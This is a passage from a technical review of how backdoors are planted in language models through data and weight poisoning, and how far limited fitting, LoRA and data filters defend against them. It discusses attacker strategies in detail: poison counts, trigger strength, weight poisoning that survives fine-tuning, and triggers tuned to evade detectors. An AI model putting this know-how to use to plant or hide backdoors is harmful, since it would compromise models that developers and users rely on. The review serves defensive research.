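Cutting the epochs gave a lower ASR and higher accuracy than cutting the learning rate, even though the run with the lower rate had half the product of epochs and learning rate. RoBERTa showed a similar pattern on film reviews, where ten epochs at a low learning rate left a stronger backdoor than one or two at a higher rate. But these are only two experiments, and Wan and colleagues note that results varied between training runs, so a gap of 8.5 points in ASR could be partly chance.

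Some of the remaining 21.4% is probably ordinary error, but measuring how much would take a clean model that also stopped after two epochs.

In both the 3-billion- and 11-billion-parameter models, the backdoor changed most after three to six epochs. Stopping at two epochs was therefore early enough, but a developer who chose four or five to improve accuracy might have gained much less protection.

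Wan and colleagues call the protection moderate. They also point out that the victim has to accept lower accuracy without knowing whether an attack is taking place.

### The model learned the poisoned examples late

Validation accuracy rose much faster than the ASR, which supports the view that pretrained models learn the task before the trigger. Wan and colleagues found further evidence for this when they tested a data filter. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model for two epochs, ranked all training examples by loss, and checked how many of the highest-loss examples they would have to discard to remove half of the poisoned ones.

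| Epochs before ranking | Share of data to discard to remove half the poison |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% |
| 2 | 6.3% |
| 6 | 53.2% |

Discarding 6.3% of the data at random would remove about six of the 100 poisoned examples. Discarding the 6.3% with the highest loss after two epochs removed 50, so at that point the model had learned most of the ordinary examples but still had high loss on many of the poisoned ones. After six epochs, ranking by loss was no better than chance.

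Some of the evidence that models learn the trigger before the task comes from measurements of loss, but here the model learned the task first by that measure too. This may be partly because Wan and colleagues chose poisoned examples whose false labels a model would rate as least likely. Such examples start with a high loss, as the result for zero epochs shows. Poisoned examples with more plausible labels would presumably be harder to catch this way.

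When they removed the top 6.3% and trained again, the ASR was 35.2%, and validation accuracy was 3.0% lower than without the filter. Stopping after two epochs gave a lower ASR but reduced validation accuracy slightly more, and it took one short training run instead of two. A developer could also do both, filtering the data after two epochs and then stopping the second run early.

### Larger models were easier to poison, with an exception

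With 100 poisoned examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was more than twice as high for the 3-billion-parameter model as for the 770-million-parameter model, so the smaller model's ASR must have been below about 46%. The 11-billion-parameter model's ASR was not noticeably higher than the 3-billion-parameter model's, but only because the 3-billion-parameter model's was already near 100%.

The same trend appeared when every label was correct. In this clean-label version, the attacker plants mildly positive texts about James Bond and labels them positive, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. One hundred such examples gave an ASR of 55.6%, compared with 24.8% on the 770-million-parameter model. With 400 examples, the ASR rose to 77.6%.

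Larger models also reached a given ASR in fewer training steps, so the period in which early stopping is safe is probably shorter for them. Stopping after two epochs protected the 3-billion-parameter model fairly well, but it might protect an 11-billion-parameter model less. Wan and colleagues count choosing a smaller model as another way to reduce capacity, alongside fewer epochs and a lower learning rate, but a smaller model would lack much of what makes a large one useful.

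The exception came from a more ambitious attack, meant to ruin the model's answers on any task whenever the trigger appeared. Wan and colleagues used 756 training tasks and tested on 119 others, including title generation and question rewriting. The poisoned examples had the trigger phrase as their answer. On new tasks, the poisoned model often broke down instead of repeating the phrase, and its answers averaged only two characters. Across all settings, its scores fell by 39.3 points when the trigger appeared but didn't fall on ordinary inputs.

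In this attack, the 770-million-parameter model's scores fell by 36.9 points and the 11-billion-parameter model's by only 25.0, so a larger model isn't always more vulnerable. This may be because the backdoor only has to make the model produce broken text. Extending "James Bond is good" to new tasks requires some understanding of what the tasks have in common, and larger models are better at that.

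The number of poisoned tasks mattered too. Scores fell by 10.6 points when 756 poisoned examples were concentrated in two tasks, and by 43 to 46 points when the same number was spread over 36 tasks. The smaller drop is only slightly more than the 8.1 points a clean model loses when the names in a text are swapped. A backdoor can thus work on the poisoned tasks and still fail on others. Early stopping might work partly by keeping the backdoor from spreading to other tasks, but the two-epoch result can't confirm this because it covers only the classification attack and only unseen tasks.

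### One epoch on Llama 3.1

Evidence from a larger and more recent model is less encouraging. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests, except when three made-up Latin-sounding words followed the request. The training data contained ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and an equal number of harmful requests followed by the trigger and a harmful answer. They trained for one epoch in batches of 32, at a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the rate Wan and colleagues used.

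The backdoor worked even though the model saw each poisoned example only once, which left no repetitions for a defender to remove. In one run with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, the model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those without it. It also refused 93% of requests with a similar but incorrect trigger, so it had learned the attacker's phrase quite precisely.

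The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The researchers fitted a formula to their results, where β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Putting numbers into it gives these rates:

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 examples in total | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
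| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

The formula depends on n only through its logarithm. Raising n from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies the logarithm by 5/3, which an attacker can offset with about 3.4 more poisoned examples (ln(5/3)/−ln(0.86)). The formula is only a summary of the data, and the researchers warn that other equations would fit about as well. For instance, it levels off at 86%, but the run with 100 poisoned examples reached 96%.

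The toy model of the race between task and trigger gives a reason to expect this. In that model, how much of the trigger a network learns depends on the trigger's share of the data multiplied by the number of training steps. If a developer adds enough clean data to make the dataset ten times as large and trains for one epoch, the trigger's share falls to a tenth but the number of steps rises tenfold, so the product stays the same. The added data trains the network more on the task without reducing its exposure to the trigger.

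A developer with a very large dataset could train for less than one epoch by using a random subset of it. If 20 of 100,000 examples were poisoned, a random tenth of the dataset would contain about two of them, and the formula then predicts an ASR of about 0.1%. Training on a tenth would not help against an attacker who had planted 300 poisoned examples, since about 30 would remain, enough for an ASR near 78%.

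### How much did a lower learning rate help Llama?

The same researchers varied the constant learning rate on datasets of 10,000 examples. At lower rates, the attacker needed more poisoned examples but could still reach a high ASR across a range of rates. GPT-3.5-turbo had shown the same trade-off. When its learning rate was 16 times lower, the attacker needed only 4.5 times as many poisoned examples for an 80% ASR. Slower training therefore gave less protection than it would in the toy model, where the learning rate and the number of poisoned examples offset each other exactly and the attacker would have needed 16 times as many.

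They also tried starting the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and lowering it steadily during the run. This roughly halved the average rate, but the results were similar as long as the poisoned examples were mixed evenly into the data.

The order of the data had a larger effect. When all the poisoned examples came at the beginning, the attack mostly failed, because the clean training that followed gradually removed the backdoor. With a constant rate, poisoned examples at the end were very effective if there were at least 100 of them. A developer who trusts some sources more than others could therefore train on the trusted data last. Later clean training isn't a problem for an attacker whose examples are spread throughout the dataset.

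These experiments also show that accuracy on the training task doesn't capture all the effects of fine-tuning. The researchers tested their models on 100 questions from each of several standard benchmarks. Llama's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 95% to 50% after fine-tuning on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, and to 75% after fine-tuning on the poisoned set. The researchers attribute part of the loss to the format, since the training data contained no multiple-choice questions. Even so, a single ordinary epoch damaged other abilities or at least made them harder to use. Gentler training might have preserved more of them, and limited fitting would then have a benefit that classifier experiments can't measure.

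### Can five examples implant a backdoor in two epochs?

In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) added a new rank-8 LoRA adapter to a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and trained it on five poisoned examples at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The ASR was 0% after one epoch and 100% after two, which amount to at most ten training steps. This seems to leave almost no time for early stopping to prevent the backdoor.

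The result is weaker evidence about limited fitting than it appears. Fu and Gao describe training on the five poisoned examples and mention no clean ones. If there were none, the model could have learned to produce the attacker's output for every input, because no example showed a different output when the trigger was absent. The test also used only 12 prompts, and success on all 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

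Clean data would probably make five poisoned examples much less effective. In Lelle's experiments, which used the same learning rate, five poisoned examples among several hundred clean ones had no effect on the smaller Qwen model but partly worked on the larger one. For Llama 3.1, the fitted formula gives an ASR of about 3% with five poisoned examples out of 1,000.

The experiment does show that "two epochs" means little by itself. Stopping then was fairly safe for Tk-Instruct, but with this LoRA adapter, trained at a learning rate 20 times higher, the attack went from no effect to complete success during the second epoch.

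### Limited fitting on free-form answers

The closest test with free-form answers comes from Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four question-answering datasets with 10% of the examples poisoned. The attacker wanted the model to answer as usual and then add a sentence telling the user to click a malicious link. The three triggers were a set of rare words, a fixed sentence, and two words placed in different parts of the prompt, such as the instruction and the question.

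They trained their undefended model with LoRA at rank 4 for three epochs, which would already be strict limits for a classifier. The ASR was still between 82% and 99% in all twelve combinations of dataset and trigger, so low rank and few epochs did not protect the model, at least at these settings.

They then tried MuScleLoRA, the stricter version of LoRA that relies on scaled inputs and a small set of trusted examples. Four of the five researchers had developed it themselves for classifiers, where it worked well. The results for inserted words were very different here:

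| Dataset | Accuracy before fine-tuning | LoRA: accuracy / ASR | MuScleLoRA: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 29.33% | 47.19% / 99.21% | 22.83% / 1.52% |
| FreebaseQA | 54.80% | 63.45% / 99.30% | 39.85% / 0% |
| NQ | 59.55% | 74.25% / 97.80% | 66.30% / 82.70% |
| CoQA | 64.66% | 70.68% / 95.98% | 63.05% / 85.54% |

On WebQA and FreebaseQA, which contain questions without accompanying text, MuScleLoRA kept the model from learning the backdoor, but the model ended up less accurate than before fine-tuning. On NQ and CoQA, where each question comes with a passage, most of the backdoor remained. Training on CoQA also took 849 minutes with MuScleLoRA, compared with 252 for ordinary LoRA.

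Wu and colleagues conclude that MuScleLoRA restricts training too much for this kind of task. That explains the loss of accuracy on the datasets without passages, but not why the backdoor survived on the other two. On those two, MuScleLoRA limited how well the model learned the task but still let it learn most of the backdoor, which is the opposite of what limited fitting should do.

Accuracy before fine-tuning is a useful baseline for any such defense. Fine-tuning on clean data improved Llama 2's accuracy by 8 to 17 points, depending on the dataset. A developer who skips fine-tuning loses that gain but avoids the backdoor entirely, so limited fitting is worthwhile only if it keeps a good part of the gain. Skipping fine-tuning isn't an option with a BERT classifier, which can't do the task until it is trained.

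Another defense in the comparison, DeCE, changes the loss function to make the model fit less closely. Against the inserted-word attack, it kept accuracy within about three points of ordinary LoRA, but the ASR stayed above 91% on all four datasets. Wu and colleagues didn't include ordinary LoRA with fewer epochs or a lower learning rate as a baseline, so it's unclear whether the simplest ways of limiting fit would have done better.

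Their own method, GraCeFul, filters the data instead. It computes each training example's gradient in the model's last layer, reduces it to its broad patterns, sorts the examples into two clusters and discards the smaller one. This brought the ASR to 0% in all twelve cases, and accuracy was at most 2.5 points below the undefended model's. However, all three triggers insert fixed words, and the method relies on poisoned examples being a minority that looks different from the rest.

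### Which classifier results hold up?

The best-supported finding is that shorter training can weaken a backdoor without seriously harming task performance. Wan and colleagues reproduced it with a larger model, a natural phrase as the trigger and tasks absent from the training data. They also found, as in the RoBERTa experiments, that cutting epochs works better than cutting the learning rate. Both comparisons used classification tasks and started from ten epochs.

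There is also good evidence that plain LoRA isn't a defense. It failed on question answering at rank 4 and on several classifier attacks at rank 8. A lower rank may still weaken the backdoor, as it did in *Poison with Style*. It is unclear whether the single bottleneck that Zhu and colleagues designed would do better than plain LoRA on instruction-tuned models, because their evidence comes from classifiers.

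The largest gap in the evidence concerns free-form answers at a normal learning rate. Wan and colleagues' attack on 756 tasks would be a good starting point because its evaluation already covers both the damage from the trigger and the quality of ordinary answers. Repeating it with checkpoints throughout the first two epochs would show whether the model becomes useful before the trigger spreads. A syntactic or stylistic trigger would also be worth testing, since limited fitting had the most difficulty keeping those out of RoBERTa, and the instruction-tuning experiments described here all used fixed words or phrases.

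## How can an attacker make up for limited fitting?

An attacker can plant more poisoned examples or use a trigger that changes more of each input. How much either helps varies widely. When Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa through their narrowest bottleneck, planting five times as many poisoned examples barely helped a word trigger, but doubling the number raised the attack success rate (ASR) of a syntax trigger from 42% to 66%.

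### More poison

In that experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained LoRA weights on SST-2 for ten epochs through a bottleneck of width 1 and varied only the poison ratio. A dash marks a ratio they did not test.

| Poison ratio | Poisoned examples | Words: clean accuracy | Words: ASR | Syntax: clean accuracy | Syntax: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 173 | 92.53% | 10.20% | – | – |
| 5% | 346 | 92.64% | 10.96% | – | – |
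| 7.5% | 519 | 92.42% | 11.51% | – | – |
| 10% | 692 | 92.48% | 11.62% | 91.98% | 42.11% |
| 12.5% | 865 | 90.66% | 14.47% | 91.93% | 48.36% |
| 15% | 1,038 | – | – | 91.82% | 53.84% |
| 17.5% | 1,211 | – | – | 91.60% | 61.62% |
| 20% | 1,384 | – | – | 91.65% | 65.90% |

The small rise in ASR for inserted words may come from ordinary classification mistakes rather than the backdoor. Most of the rise happened between 10% and 12.5%, where the attack succeeded on 26 more of the 912 negative test sentences. Over the same step, the model made 33 more mistakes on ordinary sentences. If most of those were negative sentences labeled positive, they would account for the whole increase.

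That explanation doesn't apply to the syntax results, because clean accuracy hardly changed. Each extra 2.5% of poison raised the ASR by four to eight points. Paraphrasing alone produced an ASR of about 25% on an unpoisoned BERT. If it contributed the same amount here, doubling the poison raised the part due to the backdoor from about 17 points to 41.

Wu and colleagues also varied the poison ratio for MuScleLoRA, their version of LoRA with scaled inputs and a set of trusted examples. On BERT-base, the ASR rose gradually with the poison ratio for all four standard attacks. On BERT-large, the ASR fluctuated and clean accuracy fell slightly. They consider the ASRs acceptable throughout. MuScleLoRA should resist extra poison fairly well, because the untrusted data can change the direction of a training step only through the original gradient, and the method keeps at most a tenth of that gradient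 for these models. This protection depends on the attacker being unable to poison the trusted examples.

### A few extra examples can make the difference

Lelle's May 2026 experiments varied the number of poisoned examples in much smaller steps. Lelle again fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the same 546 clean examples, this time using a rank-16 LoRA adapter. Each row averages three runs, except the row for ten poisoned examples, which reports a single run.

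| Poisoned examples | Average ASR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7% | – |
| 15 | 31.1% | 8.6 points |
| 17 | 39.4% | 7.9 points |
| 20 | 72.8% | 17.1 points |
| 22 | 68.9% | 21.7 points |
| 23 | 91.7% | 2.4 points |
| 24 | 93.9% | 6.4 points |

Increasing the number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24 tripled the ASR. Lelle always trained for 200 steps of 16 examples each, so the model saw the trigger about 86 times with 15 poisoned examples and about 135 times with 24. Average clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% at every count in that range, so the victim would have seen no warning.

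The dip at 22 examples is probably due to chance. Lelle measured the ASR on only 60 malicious prompts, and the three runs at that count differed a lot. Lelle attributes the wide spread in results between 18 and 22 examples to which malicious prompts the program picked for poisoning. This is plausible, but the random seed that picked the prompts also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

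Whatever the cause, the variation between runs makes the attack harder for someone who can't watch the victim's training run. Twenty examples worked well on average but could fail in a particular run. On another model, Llama 3.2 1B, 25 examples gave an average attack success rate of 70.6%, but one of the three runs reached only about 30%. An attacker who wants a reliable backdoor has to plant more examples than are needed on average.

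The sharp rise also suggests caution in interpreting the flat word curve on SST-2. A trigger has to outweigh the negative language around it, so the ASR can stay near its floor for a while and then jump. Zhu and colleagues tested inserted words only up to 12.5%, so their results don't show whether 20% would have worked.

### Why a change to the whole input is harder to keep out

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between their two triggers to how much text each one changes. An inserted word changes the text in one place, while a syntactic paraphrase affects the whole sentence.

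A small calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose the trigger changes the model's internal representation of one input by a vector d, and of another input by d′. In a simple linear model, a training step on the first poisoned input moves the weights in the direction of d. That step then changes the output on the second triggered input in proportion to

$$d\cdot d' = \lVert d\rVert\,\lVert d'\rVert\cos\alpha$$

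where α is the angle between the two changes. The average of this product over pairs of poisoned inputs plays the same role as the squared strength s² in the toy model of the race between task and trigger. A trigger is strong if it changes a lot and if it changes the same things each time.

As an invented example, suppose a single inserted word produces a change with a squared length of 1, always in the same direction, for a strength of 1. A fixed five-word sentence might produce a change with a squared length of 5, also always in the same direction, for a strength of 5. A paraphrase might have a squared length of 10 but an average cosine of only 0.3, because it rewrites each text differently, so its strength would be 10 × 0.3 = 3.

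Results from Wu and colleagues fit this picture fairly well. They trained BERT-base with plain LoRA on four datasets whose texts differ greatly in length:

| Dataset | Average length | ASR: words | ASR: sentence | ASR: syntax | ASR: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSOL | 13 words | 54.18% | 93.16% | 72.22% | 49.85% |
| SST-2 | 19 words | 65.57% | 96.16% | 52.96% | 57.24% |
| AG News | 38 words | 3.28% | 100% | 98.16% | 77.76% |
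| Lingspam | 695 words | 0% | 1.24% | 27.69% | 37.10% |

The fixed sentence was the strongest trigger on all three datasets of short texts. It makes up about a fifth of an average SST-2 example, but less than 1% of an average Lingspam email. On Lingspam, it had an attack success rate of 86.11% without a defense, but almost stopped working under LoRA. The syntax and style attacks, which rewrite every sentence of an email, kept more of their effect.

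Other differences between the datasets could contribute. BERT's input is limited to 512 tokens, so a trigger sentence inserted late in a long email is cut off. Lingspam is also small, with 2,604 training emails, while Wu and colleagues used 20,000 stories from AG News. Ten epochs with 32 examples per batch is about 800 training steps on Lingspam and 6,250 on AG News. The ranking of triggers also varies even among short texts. Inserted words beat the syntax trigger on SST-2 but did far worse than it on AG News.

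Zhu and colleagues' experiment with the image classifier VGG16 offers a parallel. Cutting the product of epochs and learning rate by a factor of 200 sharply lowered the ASR of a small patch and also lowered clean accuracy somewhat, but it didn't seem to help against a pattern blended into the whole picture. The blended pattern is the same in every poisoned picture and covers the whole picture, so by the calculation above it should be very strong, even though it changes each pixel only a little.

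A longer trigger isn't always stronger, though. Lelle replaced the usual trigger phrase, which cites a technical standard, with one about twice as long that claims an administrator's authorization in mostly common words. With 25 poisoned examples, the longer phrase had an average ASR of 79.4%, compared with 100% for the shorter one. Lelle suggests that the longer phrase may be weaker because it spreads the training signal over more tokens, has no rare word for the model to associate with the backdoor behavior, or resembles the suspicious prompts the model is learning to detect.

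A trigger's strength also depends on the model. After training on the shorter phrase, Qwen responded to almost any citation containing "RFC", while Llama responded to almost any prompt that began with a lowercase "per". Because models differ in which parts of a trigger they can easily use, a defender can't judge the trigger's strength from its text alone.

### How much poison offsets how much restriction?

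In the toy model, the share of a trigger that a network has learned after T steps is 1 − exp(−ηfs²T), where η is the learning rate and f the fraction of examples that contain the trigger. Suppose k of the n training examples are poisoned, and training runs for E epochs in batches of b. Then f is k/n and T is En/b, and the exponent becomes

$$\eta\cdot\frac{k}{n}\cdot s^2\cdot\frac{En}{b} = \frac{\eta\,E\,k\,s^2}{b}$$

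For a given number of epochs, how strongly the model learns the backdoor depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of poisoned examples and by s², the square of the trigger's strength. The size of the dataset cancels out. If the defender divides the learning rate by ten, the attacker can undo the effect with ten times as many poisoned examples or with a trigger whose s² is ten times as large.

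Whether an attacker can make up for limited fitting by poisoning more data depends on the initial poison ratio. Suppose the developer has been training ten times longer than the task needs, and 1% of the data is poisoned with a trigger as strong as the task feature. The model then learns 26% of the trigger. Dividing the learning rate by ten lowers this to 3%, and raising the poison ratio to 10% brings it back to 26%. An attacker who started at 10% would need as many poisoned examples as there are examples in the dataset, which is unrealistic.

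*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that the poison count matters much more than the ratio. The formula agrees, provided that training runs for a fixed number of epochs, as it did in that study. If a developer stops once the model reaches a chosen level on the task, ηEn/b stays roughly constant. The exponent for the trigger is then that constant multiplied by (k/n)s², so the ratio matters again. In the toy model, at least, a large clean dataset dilutes the poison if the developer uses it to train for fewer epochs.

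Real models don't follow the one-for-one trade exactly. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 4.5 times as much poison offset a 16-fold cut in the learning rate. If the poison needed grows as a power of the cut, the exponent is ln 4.5 / ln 16, or about 0.54, and an attacker would need only about 3.5 times as much poison to offset a tenfold cut. This is a rough estimate based on two learning rates and one model.

The formula also leaves out capacity, so it can't predict how much poison it takes to offset a lower LoRA rank or a narrower bottleneck. In Lelle's experiments, six or seven more poisoned examples made up for halving the rank.

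Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, studied a related trade-off in image classifiers. They trained models to minimize

$$L(D,w) + \beta\,L(P,w) + \lambda\,\Omega(w)$$

where w stands for the model's parameters, D is the clean data and P the poisoned data. The term Ω penalizes complicated models, and λ sets how heavily. The weight β runs from 0, where the poison has no effect, to 1, where it counts in full. If the losses are sums over examples, doubling β has the same effect as adding a second copy of every poisoned example.

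In a small two-dimensional demonstration, a classifier with λ set to 1 learned the backdoor at a low β. With the stronger restriction of λ = 10, it still learned the backdoor, but only when β was high, meaning the attack needed more poison.

On real images, Cinà and colleagues found settings at which classifiers were accurate on clean images and resisted the backdoor. They argue that a classifier has to become considerably more complex to learn a backdoor, and that a strong enough penalty prevents this. They also found that models learned the backdoor faster when the poison fraction was larger or the trigger was larger or more visible. The attacker chooses the poison fraction and the trigger, so the range of safe settings presumably shrinks as the attack gets stronger. Most of this evidence comes from simple classifiers trained to the best solution under a penalty, and it may not carry over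 to language models whose training is stopped early.

### An attacker who knows the settings

Zhu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues used only attacks that predated both defenses, and none was designed to get around limited fitting. Their results therefore show only how the defense performs against an attacker who doesn't expect it.

That second kind of attacker is realistic. The pretrained model is usually public, the attacker supplied part of the dataset and may have all of it, and many developers use default training settings. This attacker could train a copy of the model under the same restrictions and test whether the backdoor works before releasing anything. Keeping the settings secret would force the attacker to guess, but by the calculation above, a modest amount of extra poison could make up for a wrong guess about the learning rate.

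Lelle's scenario is fairly close, because the attacker runs the training and can measure the ASR before publishing the adapter. But the attacker also picks the training settings, so they have no restriction to overcome.

A fair test would let the defender choose the number of epochs, learning rate and capacity first. The attacker would then choose a trigger and the number of poisoned examples, knowing those settings. The most useful result would be the smallest number of poisoned examples that reaches, say, a 50% ASR, with and without the restriction. Measuring ASR at one fixed poison ratio can make a defense look strong when a few more examples would defeat it.

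The defender has one advantage, which is acting second. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* points out that the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model.

### What a stronger attack costs the attacker

A larger number of poisoned examples is easier to find, even by hand. Suppose a developer reads 50 random examples from a dataset of 10,000. If 20 of the 10,000 are poisoned, the chance of seeing at least one is about 10%. If the attacker plants 200 to overcome a restriction on fitting, the chance rises to about 64%. The developer still has to recognize the example as poisoned, which is easier when a hostile review is labeled positive than when every label is correct.

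The share of the data an attacker can poison also depends on their access to it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one common pretraining dataset. In a very large dataset, that is still a very large number of examples. Ratios of 10% or 20%, as in the SST-2 experiments, are far higher and are more plausible when the attacker publishes the whole fine-tuning dataset.

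It would be convenient for defenders if the triggers that survive limited fitting were also the easiest to filter out. For most of the filters that Wu and colleagues tested on BERT-base and SST-2, the reverse was true:

| Defense | How it looks for the attack | ASR: sentence | ASR: syntax | ASR: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.89% | 93.53% | 77.19% |
| ONION | Words that make the text less probable | 49.78% | 96.05% | 81.76% |
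| BKI | Words with an unusual effect on the output | 33.05% | 94.85% | 82.46% |
| STRIP | Predictions that survive random word changes | 28.62% | 90.57% | 78.62% |
| RAP | Predictions that survive an added disturbance | 27.19% | 89.14% | 79.38% |
| CUBE | Outliers among the model's internal representations | 37.94% | 45.61% | 22.43% |

The four filters that look for suspicious words or test single inputs barely worked against syntax and style triggers. CUBE did much better because it groups the training examples by how the model represents them, instead of looking for a particular word. It then removes the outliers and retrains the model. A trigger that changes the whole text should push the poisoned examples further from the others, making the backdoor easier to teach but the examples easier for CUBE to find.

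However, CUBE isn't dependable. On BERT-large, it lowered the syntax trigger's attack success rate to 21.93% but left the inserted-sentence trigger's at 100%. Limited fitting is also weak against inserted sentences, so combining it with CUBE wouldn't necessarily stop attacks that use them.

A stronger backdoor can also be easier to detect in the finished model. Lelle built a detector that puts various phrases in front of malicious prompts and counts how often the model labels those prompts harmless. When none of the test phrases resembled the trigger, the detector missed four or five of 30 poisoned adapters, depending on the statistic used. All the adapters it missed had been trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, a range in which the attack was unreliable. It caught every adapter trained on 20 or more.

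An attacker who adds poisoned examples to make the backdoor reliable also makes it easier for the defender to find by chance, partly because phrases similar to the trigger also activate a well-learned backdoor. With 15 poisoned examples, the attack success rate on Qwen was 25% for the exact trigger and 16% for citations of other standards in the same series. With 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%.

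The longer phrase about an administrator's authorization largely avoided that problem. Its backdoor responded to small variations of the phrase and to almost nothing else. When the test phrases included neither the trigger nor a variation of it, one of the detector's two statistics didn't distinguish the poisoned adapters from a clean one, and the other clearly flagged only two of the three. The backdoor's ASR was about 20 points lower, but it was much harder to find.

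## What if the downloaded model already contains the backdoor?

Limited fitting tends to preserve a backdoor that is already in the model. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a backdoored LLaMA model on clean film reviews. When the trigger was an inserted sentence, full fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate to 14.19%, but LoRA left it at 100%.

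In a weight poisoning attack, the attacker trains a backdoor into a pretrained model and publishes it, perhaps as a copy of a well-known model or as a version specialized for some field. The victim downloads the model and fine-tunes it on clean data. Limited fitting is meant to stop a model from learning a backdoor during fine-tuning, but here a defense has to make the model forget one it already has.

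### Clean data rarely touches the trigger

In the toy model of the race between task and trigger, fine-tuning on clean data would never weaken a planted backdoor. No clean example contains the trigger, so the trigger's weight gets no gradient and keeps the value the attacker gave it. In real models, fine-tuning does weaken backdoors to some extent, because the task and the trigger share parameters and training on the task changes them.

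Kurita and colleagues wrote down how much. Let L_P be the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's label, which is low when the backdoor works, and L_FT the loss on the victim's clean data. One fine-tuning step at learning rate η changes L_P by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_P\cdot\nabla L_{FT}$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative, so L_P rises and the backdoor weakens. The change is proportional to η, so a victim who takes smaller or fewer steps erases less of the backdoor.

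The attacker can use the same formula to steer training toward weights that clean fine-tuning won't disturb. Kurita and colleagues' method, RIPPLe, does this by adding a penalty whenever the product of the gradients is negative. The attacker doesn't need the victim's data, because a public dataset for a similar task gives a good enough estimate of the gradient.

In one experiment, BERT was backdoored with a stronger version of RIPPLe, and then all its parameters were fine-tuned on clean SST-2 data. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the attack success rate was still 100% after three epochs. Raising the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁵ lowered attack success to 65.0% and clean accuracy by about two points. This is the opposite of the advice for poisoned data, where a lower learning rate helped. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) reports the same trend for a backdoored BERT on three tasks, along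 with the same risk to clean performance at high learning rates.

A high learning rate doesn't reliably remove the backdoor either. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), fine-tuning at 1 × 10⁻⁴ cut the ASR of RIPPLe on SST-2 to 18.0%, not far above the 8.9% of a clean model. But fine-tuning mostly changes a model's upper layers. When the attacker trained every layer's output to respond to the trigger, so that the lower layers carried the backdoor too, the ASR after the same fine-tuning was 56.5%.

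### Full fine-tuning against LoRA

Zhao and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with several PEFT methods. They planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA using either SST-2 itself or the IMDB film reviews, and then fine-tuned the models on clean SST-2 data. The table gives the ASR after fine-tuning:

| Model and trigger | Planted with IMDB: full | Planted with IMDB: LoRA | Planted with SST-2: full | Planted with SST-2: LoRA |
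|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, inserted word | 77.63% | 99.70% | 45.80% | 98.35% |
| BERT, inserted sentence | 68.24% | 100% | 77.34% | 99.23% |
| BERT, fixed syntax | 67.88% | 79.32% | 87.97% | 98.38% |
| RoBERTa, inserted word | 13.75% | 99.74% | 44.73% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, inserted sentence | 9.35% | 87.09% | 27.53% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, fixed syntax | 58.45% | 71.10% | 79.24% | 97.91% |
| LLaMA, inserted word | 33.66% | 100% | 35.97% | 100% |
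| LLaMA, inserted sentence | 14.19% | 100% | 99.67% | 100% |
| LLaMA, fixed syntax | 47.19% | 70.85% | 92.30% | 98.57% |

Fine-tuning with LoRA left a higher attack success rate than full fine-tuning in all 18 comparisons. Clean accuracy did not reveal the backdoor. The LLaMA models backdoored with IMDB using either inserted trigger were around 96% accurate after LoRA fine-tuning, about the same as a model that had never been poisoned.

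In these experiments, full fine-tuning brought the attack success rate below 20% in only three cases, all with backdoors planted using IMDB. Backdoors planted with the victim's own dataset usually survived better, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the smaller shift between the two rounds of training. Full fine-tuning was much more effective in earlier work cited by the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), where it virtually eliminated the backdoor.

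Their results for P-tuning, a PEFT method that trains a few vectors to act as a prompt, suggest that the number of trainable parameters matters. On RoBERTa models backdoored with IMDB, the average ASR was 90.43% with the original P-tuning and 58.83% with P-tuning v2, which trains more parameters. The gap was only about six points when the attacker used SST-2.

Zhao and colleagues use the backdoor's persistence to detect inputs that contain the trigger. They make a second copy of the poisoned model and train it with PEFT on the clean examples with randomly assigned labels. The copy's confidence on ordinary reviews is then near 50%, but it still links the trigger to the attacker's label. If its confidence on an input exceeds a threshold such as 70%, the system rejects the input. Otherwise the main model classifies it.

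For LLaMA with LoRA, this detector lowered the ASR of the inserted-word and inserted-sentence triggers from 100% to 0% and reduced clean accuracy by less than two points. It was less effective against the syntactic trigger, whose ASR was still 29.04% for the backdoor planted with IMDB and 55.34% for the one planted with SST-2.

### Is low rank to blame?

In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen attribute LoRA's failure to overwrite a backdoor to the small size of its updates and the directions in which they point. They argue that the updates' low rank, which limits their capacity, is not the main cause.

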